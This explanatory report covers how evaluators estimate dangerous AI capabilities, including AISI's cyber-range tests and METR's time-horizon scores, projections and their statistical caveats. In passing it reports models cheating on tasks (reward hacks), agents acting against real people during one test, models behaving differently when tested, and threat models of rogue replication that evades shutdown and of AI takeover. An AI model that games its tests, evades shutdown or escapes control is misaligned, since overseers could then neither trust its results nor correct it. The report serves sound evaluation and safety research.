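# Estimating dangerous AI capabilities from tests that are safe to run

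## Why some AI capabilities are estimated instead of tested

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model has a skill that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding someone through making a biological weapon. AI companies run these evaluations on their own models, and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run them too. Some of what they want to know would require tests that are irresponsible or impractical to run. In those cases, evaluators collect results on tasks that are safe and affordable, fit a formula to the results, and use it to estimate what they cannot observe.

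One such question is whether a model could carry out a full attack on a defended company network. In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising intrusions. This range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. The model finished all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts, so it can attack a small, weakly defended network once it has a foothold inside. But the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI writes that it "cannot say for sure" how the model would do against a well-defended system.

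AISI then built a harder range, which its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes as a simulated company network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, a model from OpenAI, broke into the network in all 12 runs, and its predecessor GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. But no defenders were monitoring this network either. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the other gaps: AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, and a router misconfiguration let the models reach internal services from the start. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter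 Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. The tests are now much closer to answering the April question, but they have not answered it yet.

### Five reasons a test may be out of reach

The *target regime* is the set of conditions that evaluators want to draw conclusions about but cannot run tests in. The *observable regime* is the range of tasks, models, query counts and settings in which they can collect results safely and affordably. The two regimes differ for five reasons.

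Some capabilities can't be tested directly because the test itself would be harmful. An evaluator can't let a novice make a pathogen to find out whether a model helps, for example. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, acknowledges that because of legal and safety problems, even the most realistic simulations use *proxy tasks*, which are harmless but need skills similar to those of the dangerous task. Test materials can also be hazardous. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) points out that other people could train their models on a dataset of dangerous tasks, and compares some deliberate training of dangerous models for research to gain-of-function work in virology.

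Fraud, manipulation and intrusion need real people or real systems as targets. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises, and that they should not try to after recent failures of containment. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) recounts such a failure, in which agents with internet access took sustained action against real people during a test. AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations.

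Tests can miss dangerous behavior that is rare. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in a million queries, an evaluator who sends 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it. If the public then sends 100 million queries, the model will give that answer about 100 times.

Some tests would also take too long to run. GPT-6 Astra's median run through Zero Energy took 42.6 hours. Evaluators can run several attempts at once, but they cannot shorten a single attempt, so if a model needs three months to finish a project, the test also takes three months. The Frontier Model Forum says a typical in-depth assessment takes from a few days to a couple of weeks.

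Lastly, the model may not exist yet. Developers acknowledge that some models may be unsafe even to create, since someone could steal them or they could act on their own, so developers have to decide whether to create them before there is anything to test. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) separates existing models from future ones because evaluators can interact with existing models but can only infer what future ones will do.

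### The parts of an estimate

Every estimate of this kind has the same parts, even when they aren't stated. The right-hand column shows what they would be for the defended network.

| Part | Meaning | Defended network |
|---|---|---|
| Observable | A quantity that evaluators measure in the observable regime and use as evidence about the target regime | Share of attack steps that a model completes on a simulated range |
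| Measurement model | A formula with fitted parameters that links test results to a capability and predicts results not yet seen | A curve that gives the chance of success for each level of difficulty |
| Transport assumption | The assumption that a relationship fitted in the observable regime also holds in the target regime | A live security team makes the task harder but does not change its nature |
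| Target regime | The conditions of interest, closed to testing | A working company network with people defending it |
| Error estimate | A judgement of the *extrapolation error*, the difference between the prediction for the target regime and what is true there | How far the predicted chance of a successful attack may be off |

Estimates depend most on the transport assumption, which is that patterns found in tests evaluators can run also hold in conditions they can't test. This assumption also has the least evidence behind it, because data from the tests they can run cannot confirm it. Evaluators can run a *backtest*, in which they fit the method on older data only and check its predictions against newer data they already have. This is worth doing, but the newer data also come from tests that somebody could run, so a method that predicts next year's scores on simulated cyber ranges may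 still fail to predict performance on a live network.

*Calibration* has two meanings in this field. Calibrating a measurement model means fitting its parameters to observed results. Forecasts are well calibrated when events happen about as often as predicted, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. A measurement model can closely match every test result and still produce badly calibrated forecasts, for instance if the relationship it fits changes just beyond the hardest task tested.

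The observables also depend on how hard the evaluators tried to get the model's best performance. This effort is called *elicitation*, and it can involve prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a case where GPT-4 Turbo first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (a common kind of memory error) in a security benchmark. When another team gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can establish a lower bound on a capability but never an upper bound. AISI similarly calls its findings on Zero Energy "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. An estimate that starts from poorly elicited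 results is therefore likely to be too low even before any extrapolation.

Barnett and Thiergart note that failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if success on it is necessary for success on the dangerous task. If the model could cause the same harm in a way the evaluators did not think of, they learn little from its failure on the proxy.

### The S-shaped curve

Most of the measurement models in use share one shape. They give each AI model a number for its ability and each task a number for its difficulty, on the same scale, and make the chance of success depend on ability minus difficulty:

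P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the ability, b is the difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. The chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty. It rises towards 100% as ability increases above difficulty and falls towards zero as ability drops below it, so the curve is S-shaped.

Suppose a model passes 88% of tasks at difficulty 1 and 73% at difficulty 2. A curve with ability 3 and steepness 1 fits both results. Experts rate the dangerous task, which nobody may run, at difficulty 7, where the curve predicts about a 2% chance of success. If the second result had been 80% instead of 73%, a difference that chance can easily produce in 50 runs, the fitted curve would be flatter and the prediction for the dangerous task would be 16%. A change of seven percentage points on one safe test would therefore raise the estimate about ninefold, even if the formula and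 the experts' difficulty rating are correct.

Task difficulty is often measured by the time a skilled human takes. A model's *time horizon* is the task length, measured this way, at which its estimated chance of success equals a stated value, usually 50% or 80%. The best-known example is METR's time horizon, which is fitted to timed software tasks.

The flat top of the curve causes a different problem called *saturation*, in which a model passes nearly every task in a test and the test no longer shows how capable it is. With steepness 1, a model whose ability exceeds the difficulty by 4 succeeds 98% of the time, and one whose ability exceeds it by 6 succeeds 99.8% of the time. Telling them apart takes hundreds of runs, though the second model may be far more dangerous on harder tasks. One of AISI's cyber test suites ran into this problem in May 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber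 capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly 100% of the time on the suite's longest tasks, even with a cap on how much text they could process per task. AISI's researchers said that without the cap, success rates would be too high to calculate a time horizon reliably.

### Capability, risk and the thresholds in safety policies

A capability is something a model can do, while a risk is the prospect that harm follows, which also depends on factors outside the model. For example, someone who learns about uranium enrichment from a model still needs centrifuges. CSIS pictures each actor on a partly built ladder to a harmful outcome. A state weapons programme already has most of the rungs, such as money, staff and materials, while a novice has few, so adding the same rungs with AI has very different results for each.

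To estimate risk from a measured capability, the Frontier Model Forum suggests combining the improvement a model gives its users with the number of potential actors, how likely they are to pursue harmful goals, and their chance of success under real conditions. Testing the model doesn't measure the last three. In the Zero Energy case, AISI noted that a real attacker would still have to get around the safeguards on the public model, gain initial access, and avoid or outpace the people watching the network. Shevlane and colleagues also distinguish what a model is able to do from its propensity to do it. A separate difficulty is that a model may behave differently in a safe test than in real use.

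Several AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have published safety frameworks that contain *capability thresholds*, which are abilities that would make the risk intolerable unless safeguards are in place. The Frontier Model Forum's standard example is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Companies define thresholds by capability largely because they can learn something about what a model can do, but can't observe how many people would attempt an attack. These thresholds still describe what a model could help people do in the real world. No company will watch a novice deploy a weapon to find out whether its model has crossed a threshold, so it has to estimate whether each new model has.

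Estimates are least reliable when a model is close to the threshold for a dangerous capability, which is also when they matter most. The Frontier Model Forum observes that even large measurement errors are tolerable when a model is far below the threshold, but close to it, a small gain on a benchmark may correspond to meaningful progress towards the capability.

### Early warning signs, and how early they are

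For models that do not exist yet, the approach also assumes that weaker warning signs will appear before the dangerous capability does. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues described how a developer could use such signs before a large training run: study earlier and smaller models, try to forecast the planned run's results, and delay or shrink the run if the signs are bad. The main limit they identified is that some capabilities emerge only at greater scale and show few signs in small models.

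Under company policies, evaluators choose *precursor capabilities*, which they expect a model to acquire before the dangerous one, and design proxy tasks to test for them. If a model passes, development or deployment stops until precautions are ready. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability is called the "safety buffer". Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe two ways this buffer can fail. It may be shorter than the interval between evaluations, so that a model crosses it unobserved. Or there may be no buffer, for example because one underlying improvement produces both capabilities at once. Better elicitation can have the same effect suddenly, without new training.

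They argue only that nobody can currently justify the assumption, not that it is false. They accept that some capabilities appear in a predictable order. For example, a model will probably manage basic programming before it writes complicated code with a hidden back door. They also accept that late discovery may be good enough for preventing misuse by outsiders, because a developer who finds the capability after training can still withhold the model, provided nobody steals it. But if a model might act against its developers' wishes, training and internal use may already be dangerous, and a test at the end of training comes too late.

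Even a reliable precursor gives its warning only if tests pick it up. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, work this out in a theoretical model. They place danger on a single scale and take as the estimate the highest level that any test has detected, so the estimate can fall short of the truth but never exceed it. If the threshold is y\*, the AI system's true level is y_t, and r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at level u, the chance that the tests reveal the crossing is

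1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y\* to y_t.

With a constant sensitivity of r = 1, a system one unit past the threshold has a 63% chance of being detected, and a system three units past it has a 95% chance. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured r for real tests and real dangers hardly fit on one scale. Detection would still lag with other values, though. Unless tests at and just above the threshold are close to perfect, some systems will cross it unnoticed.

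Zero Energy offers some evidence for and against the assumption. As the assumption predicts, a model solved the weakly defended range before other models solved the hardened one, but the interval was short. The Romanian outlet cursdeguvernare.ro reports in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* that GPT-6 Astra came out five months after the April result, which is as long as AISI spent building the harder range. The article also reports that progress outran AISI's forecasts, although AISI had kept revising them upwards all year. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The success rate on that range alone would have given no warning, because the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in every run it completed.

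## METR's time horizon, a capability score fitted to timed software tasks

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, publishes time horizons for leading AI models. Its main figure is the 50% horizon. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

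A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so it may be far from 50% on a particular 12-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where the scores appear, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So even an accurate horizon doesn't show whether the model can do one particular task of that length, which is often what an evaluator of dangerous capabilities wants to know.

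### From timed tasks to a fitted curve

Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the task suite that METR used from early 2026, has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. Sixty-six are very short software tasks, 157 come from a collection called HCAST, and 5 come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning optimisation problems. The tasks take humans from about one second to more than 20 hours. All are self-contained, and a program can mark each attempt as a pass or a fail.

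METR measures how long the tasks take humans by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do them as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI models. It leaves out failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times, so successful attempts of 1 hour and 4 hours give 2 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that there are typically about four attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

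To test a model, METR's staff connect it to a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and returns the results of its actions. They adjust this setup on a small separate set of tasks, then run the model six to eight times on each task in the main suite. Reviewers look for reward hacks, in which the model passes a task without really doing it. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

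METR then fits this formula to the results of each model separately:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is the S-shaped curve from the previous section, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. The fit finds the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Each task's weight is one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts four times as much as a family of one, rather than 16 times.

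The formula also gives the horizon at any other success rate. The odds of failure, (1 − p)/p, equal (t/h)^β, and solving for t gives

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose two models both have a 50% horizon of 12 hours but different slopes. The last row applies the formula to a project of one working month, which METR counts as 167 hours.

| | Slope β = 0.8 | Slope β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 12 hours | 12 hours |
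| 80% horizon | 2.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% horizon | 2.3 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Chance of success on a one-month project | 11% | 17% |

The model with the shallower slope is less reliable on short tasks and more likely to succeed at very long ones. METR's published figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a slope close to 0.6. Little data supports the 99% row or the last row, because the suite has no task longer than 30 hours and far too few short ones to measure 99% reliability. Writing for METR, one of the original time horizon paper's main authors estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each bracket of task lengths. Almost all of those tasks would also have to be free of faults. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

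The same author warns that the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement. The fitted curve has only two parameters, so its top and bottom can't shift independently, and a model that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

### How far the modelling choices move the score

In March 2026 METR found a mistake in its fitting procedure. The code penalized steep slopes (regularization), which made every curve slightly too shallow. This had raised the 50% horizon for the strongest models, and correcting it lowered recent scores by up to 20%. METR then tested how much other choices mattered, mostly using Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the longest horizon at the time.

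| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a pass | about 9 h |
| Use one common slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correct for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Use only the private tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Use only the private tasks and correct for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is the strangest, because better results on easy tasks lower the score. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. In the fitting procedure, a failure where the curve gave a 99.9% chance of success adds ten times the penalty of a failure where it gave 50%. A shallower curve reduces that penalty, but it also crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR replaced those failures with passes, the curve steepened, the 50% horizon fell by a quarter and the 80% horizon nearly doubled.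 Among the models METR tested, only Opus 4.6 showed a substantial drop in its 50% horizon, probably because there are too few long tasks to constrain that end of its curve.

METR also tried about ten other ways of drawing the curve, some of which allow for a small chance of failure on any task. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. To compare the curves, METR left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the model's remaining results, and checked how well it predicted the results on the missing family. The logistic curve with one slope for all models did best on both measures of error, which suggests that the slopes fitted separately to each model mostly reflected noise. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 12 measures of their own, and the common slope did best on 11. If all models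 share a slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, and a separate chart of 80% horizons adds no information. The test covers only task lengths already in the suite, so it can't show which curve is right for longer tasks.

The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from RE-Bench. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five RE-Bench tasks, and Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor on four of those five. On one, the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that the model hadn't trained on these tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that it had memorised them. METR attributes the improvement to Opus 4.6 being unusually good at optimisation problems. If so, the score of 12 hours is genuine, but a handful of tasks of one type account for nearly five hours of it.

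METR is least sure about noise in the human times. It estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. These errors don't cancel out among the longest tasks in the suite, because a task is more likely to be listed there if its length was overestimated. The longest tasks are therefore probably shorter than listed, and the strongest models' horizons are probably too high.

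To estimate how much noise in the task times raises the horizons, METR added more noise, measured the increase, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the usual estimate for Opus 4.6 by roughly 25% to 40%. But that extrapolation goes beyond the data and is unstable. Adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. METR can't rule out a true correction as small as zero or as large as 60%. A cruder check, which caps every task at 8 hours, lowered recent scores by only 10% to 15%.

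METR concludes that results from reasonable choices generally stay within its published margins of error, and that the choice of tasks matters more than which curve is fitted to them. It calculates the margins by randomly resampling task families, tasks and attempts many times and refitting the curve each time. For Opus 4.6, the 95% interval is 5.3 to 66 hours, and the value in the table's last row is right at the bottom of that range.

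### Whether human time measures difficulty

The score assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people adds the same amount of difficulty for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, tested this assumption by replacing the straight line between log time and difficulty with a flexible curve shared by all models. Their fuller version also lets each task's difficulty differ from what would be expected from its length and family.

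They found the relationship close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task in this suite is hardly more difficult for AI models than a two-minute one. A model that improves a little there can therefore gain a lot of horizon. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The jump from GPT-4 to o1, from 4 minutes to 40, falls mostly within the flat stretch, so it probably reflects a smaller gain in ability than the ratio suggests. Their curves also predicted held-out results better than the straight line did. Their finding makes a tenfold increase in horizon harder to interpret, though they don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart. If the relationship bends in a range with plenty of tasks, it may also bend beyond 30 hours, where the suite has no tasks.

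Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR based its human completion times on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. METR describes the people it timed as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. It says its times probably overstate how long an expert would need on the job, because the people it timed start each task without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer. METR's time horizon author adds that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster, and that consistency mattered most.

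That reply works for comparisons between models, since a faster group of workers would shorten all the horizons together. It doesn't help someone who wants to know what 12 hours means for a real project. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated that every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3 if METR's workers as a group were faster or slower than they should be by as much as individual workers differ from each other. The growth rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

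Leaving out failed human attempts also biases the times, because the people who finish a hard task tend to be the fast ones. When ErnestScribbler included the failures, horizons rose by between 28% and 47%. The author at METR had defended the omission by arguing that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length, though he accepted that counting failures would make the measured task times longer. Correcting for failures changes horizons about as much as correcting for noise, but in the opposite direction. The two corrections may roughly cancel, but nobody has yet fitted a model that includes both.

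### Running out of long tasks

To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both tasks the model mostly fails and tasks it mostly passes. Lee points out that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little to set an upper limit on its ability. Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the suite has far fewer long tasks and that their human times are more often guesses. The interval for Opus 4.6 extends to 66 hours, more than twice the length of the longest task, so no result on this suite could confirm or rule out that upper figure.

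The uncertainty in METR's estimates had been growing. For earlier models, the margin was about a factor of two in each direction. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but the interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, and the author at METR wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite.

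METR has responded with harder tasks. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about one working week. Harder tasks give the suite room to measure stronger models for a while, but calibrating them takes a lot of human time, since a single attempt at a week-long task takes a professional a week.

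METR has also tried a measure that doesn't score tasks as pass or fail. Its *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which a person and an AI model achieve the same improvement. The model achieves more on smaller budgets, and the person on larger ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR put the human cost at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, a figure it calls very uncertain. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend per run, had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. The measure isn't limited by the length of the longest test task, but so far it covers only one project.

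### Tidy tasks and real work

Most real work is less tidy than METR's tasks. In the original paper of March 2025, METR's researchers listed several systematic differences: a program can score every task, no other people or AI agents are involved, resources are rarely tight, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. They also rated the tasks for messiness, and Witkin argues that they should have led with the results on the messier half, because no model succeeded on more than 30% of those tasks. The models in that paper are now old, so the 30% figure is weak evidence about current ones.

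METR agrees that models do worse on messier tasks. In later work, it found that models' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result and not just whether it passes automatic tests. Training may widen this gap because, as a METR researcher explains, developers can train models on any task that a program can grade, so models get a lot of practice at the kind of task that is easiest to put in a benchmark.

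The November update tested this more directly, with tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, as Newsroom America reports.

AI companies have begun to publish results from their own work, which gives an outside check on the score. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%. Success also varied by type of work, which a single time horizon does not show. It ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

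Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses these data to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what models can do. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, and about 9 minutes at Google. Fitting METR's formula to the two October figures for OpenAI, with each bracket represented by its geometric midpoint, gives a similar 80% horizon of 16 minutes, with a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and a slope of about 0.66. This is only a rough check, because a two-parameter curve always fits two data points exactly.

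Naam says that METR-style estimates are 33 times too high for OpenAI. But he takes those estimates from a general benchmark index, because METR had not measured the newest models. The chart's own 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was about 4 hours, which is 15 times OpenAI's figure. Some of that gap may come from different ways of timing tasks. Naam notes that an expert in the field might finish a METR task in as little as a tenth of the listed time, so if OpenAI estimated hours for its own researchers, it would list the same task as much shorter. The comparison also mixes models from different companies and months. Even so, the gap is a strong reason not to read METR's hours as hours of ordinary work inside a company.

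The gaps between fields are larger still. When METR applied the same method elsewhere, mathematics gave horizons similar to those for software, but visual computer use (operating programs by looking at the screen) gave horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. A METR researcher attributes the shorter horizons to causes such as poor perception, and puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The method fails altogether on some collections of tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price, which should roughly track the hours it takes, and a model's chance of success. Before applying a software horizon to a dangerous task in another field, an evaluator would therefore need evidence that the time humans take predicts a model's success in that field.

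Very long horizons are also hard to interpret. Most human projects that last for months involve other people, while every task in the suites METR used before November was self-contained. The author at METR asks whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. He writes that there is no right answer, because METR had no tasks in which a model works back and forth with a person.

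## Two projections of agent capability and how they turned out

In November 2025, METR used the time horizons of existing models to judge whether models OpenAI had not yet built could pose a catastrophic risk. AISI was tracking the growth of models' cyber skills in a similar way. Models released since then make it possible to check both projections.

### METR's six-month projection for OpenAI

When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, METR evaluated it for two dangers. One is *AI R&D automation*, in which AI makes AI researchers more than ten times faster or otherwise makes AI capabilities grow rapidly. The other is *rogue replication*, in which AI systems acquire the resources they need to run without people and evade shutdown. METR regards both as precursors to an AI takeover. Either could happen inside a company before it releases a model, so METR wanted an upper limit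 on how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months. It did not assess misuse, the model's alignment or sabotage inside AI companies.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. This fitted the earlier trend, so METR projected the trend forward in three steps:

1. It resampled its data at random many times. From each resample it calculated both the model's horizon and the rate at which the horizons of OpenAI's models had grown over the past years.
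2. It moved the starting point of each projection 60 days into the past, because OpenAI might have had similarly capable models running internally before the release.
3. It extended all the growth curves and, for each future date, took the value that 97.5% of them fell below.

The result was a worst-case horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

METR calculated the starting horizon and the growth rate together because their errors are linked. For example, a resample with few hard tasks raises every model's horizon.

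The figure was cautious, as the doubling times needed to reach it show. With the 60-day shift, the projection to mid-April covers about 211 days. Starting from 2 hours 42 minutes, horizons would have to double every 91 days to reach 13 hours 25 minutes. Starting from 5 hours 50 minutes, the top of the interval, doubling every 176 days would be enough. METR's original paper had found a doubling time of about seven months over the long run and about four months more recently, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell between the two.

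But the doubling time depends heavily on the years included, and also on the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares estimates from its original suite of 170 tasks with those from the expanded suite of 228. The last column of the table starts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's central estimate and applies the newer rates over the same 211 days.

| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, expanded suite | Projected horizon, mid-April 2026 |
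|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 5.7 hours |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 8.2 hours |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 14 hours |

These rates describe the leading models from all developers, whereas METR's projection used only OpenAI's models. Even so, the central projection in the last row, which uses the fastest growth rate, already exceeds what METR had called a worst case. The resampling could not account for this because it varied the tasks and attempts within one suite, and METR then changed the suite. The new tasks lowered the horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones, which made growth look faster. METR believes the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

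In its November report, METR set its final upper limit at 20 hours to allow for other ways of extrapolating the trend. It also warned that a breakthrough in algorithms or an especially large increase in computing power could break the trend, and that it had been making projections of this kind for only about eight months.

### From 20 hours to "low risk"

To translate a 20-hour horizon into a level of risk, METR first considered what a model below that limit would still fail to do. It would have less than a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a software engineer more than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it. METR expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter as long, so the model would also fail more than 20% of the time on some day-long tasks.

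METR then argued that even these figures overstate what agents can do in practice. Earlier agents had solved many hour-long programming problems in the test suite but made catastrophic errors when they stocked a vending machine or organised a simple party. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source developers gained little or nothing from AI tools, even on short tasks, although the best models already had horizons of about an hour. METR therefore treated benchmark results as a rough upper limit on real-world ability.

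If AI researchers need more than 10% as long to check an AI's code as to write it themselves, the AI cannot make their work ten times faster, even if it writes the code instantly. A tenfold acceleration would therefore require nearly complete automation of engineering with minimal oversight, and METR thought that models this unreliable could not provide it. Rogue replication would also require reliability, since an agent would have to keep its resources while police and fraud investigators tried to stop it. METR concluded that the risk of takeover from OpenAI's on-trend agents over the following six months was very low.

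METR never gave a horizon at which either danger would begin. It compared a calculated limit of 20 hours with its judgement of what the dangers require, so a reader can't tell whether a limit of 30 or 100 hours would have changed the conclusion. The premise about benchmarks is also an assumption that doesn't follow from the fitted curve. It takes the gap METR saw with earlier agents to hold for later ones, but that gap can shrink.

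There were signs of this within the six months. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, presents new data suggesting that recent models do speed up developers materially. The true effect was probably larger than the raw data showed, because some developers refused to take part or withheld work they expected AI to accelerate. The early-2025 trial no longer described the models METR was making predictions about, though a material speed-up may still be far short of tenfold, and agents may still handle vending machines badly.

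### What METR checked and what it took on trust

METR relied on several assurances from OpenAI that it did not verify:

- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
- The measured capabilities matched what OpenAI expected from the increase in training compute.
- OpenAI knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results, and had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically.
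- OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety work, and people oversaw any security-critical functions it performed.

OpenAI also shared confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour limit. METR had already chosen the 60-day shift, and says the information made it more confident. Outsiders cannot check this, and the size of the shift matters. If OpenAI's internal models had been 120 days ahead and horizons were doubling every four months, the worst case would have been about 19 hours, just under the limit.

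OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve the report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR advises against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR could check some possible errors. It reviewed 385 runs and found 14 in which the model had cheated. Counting these as successes would have raised the horizon to about 3 hours 48 minutes. Leaving out seven faulty tasks as well would have raised it to 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval reaching 17.4 hours. METR also tested the model on two projects of more than 20 hours each and scored the results by hand. The model failed all five attempts at each project, including attempts by an earlier version, just as GPT-5 had.

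METR also checked the effect of the *token budget*, the amount of text a model may process during an attempt, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget until then, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. A larger budget would therefore probably not have improved the results much.

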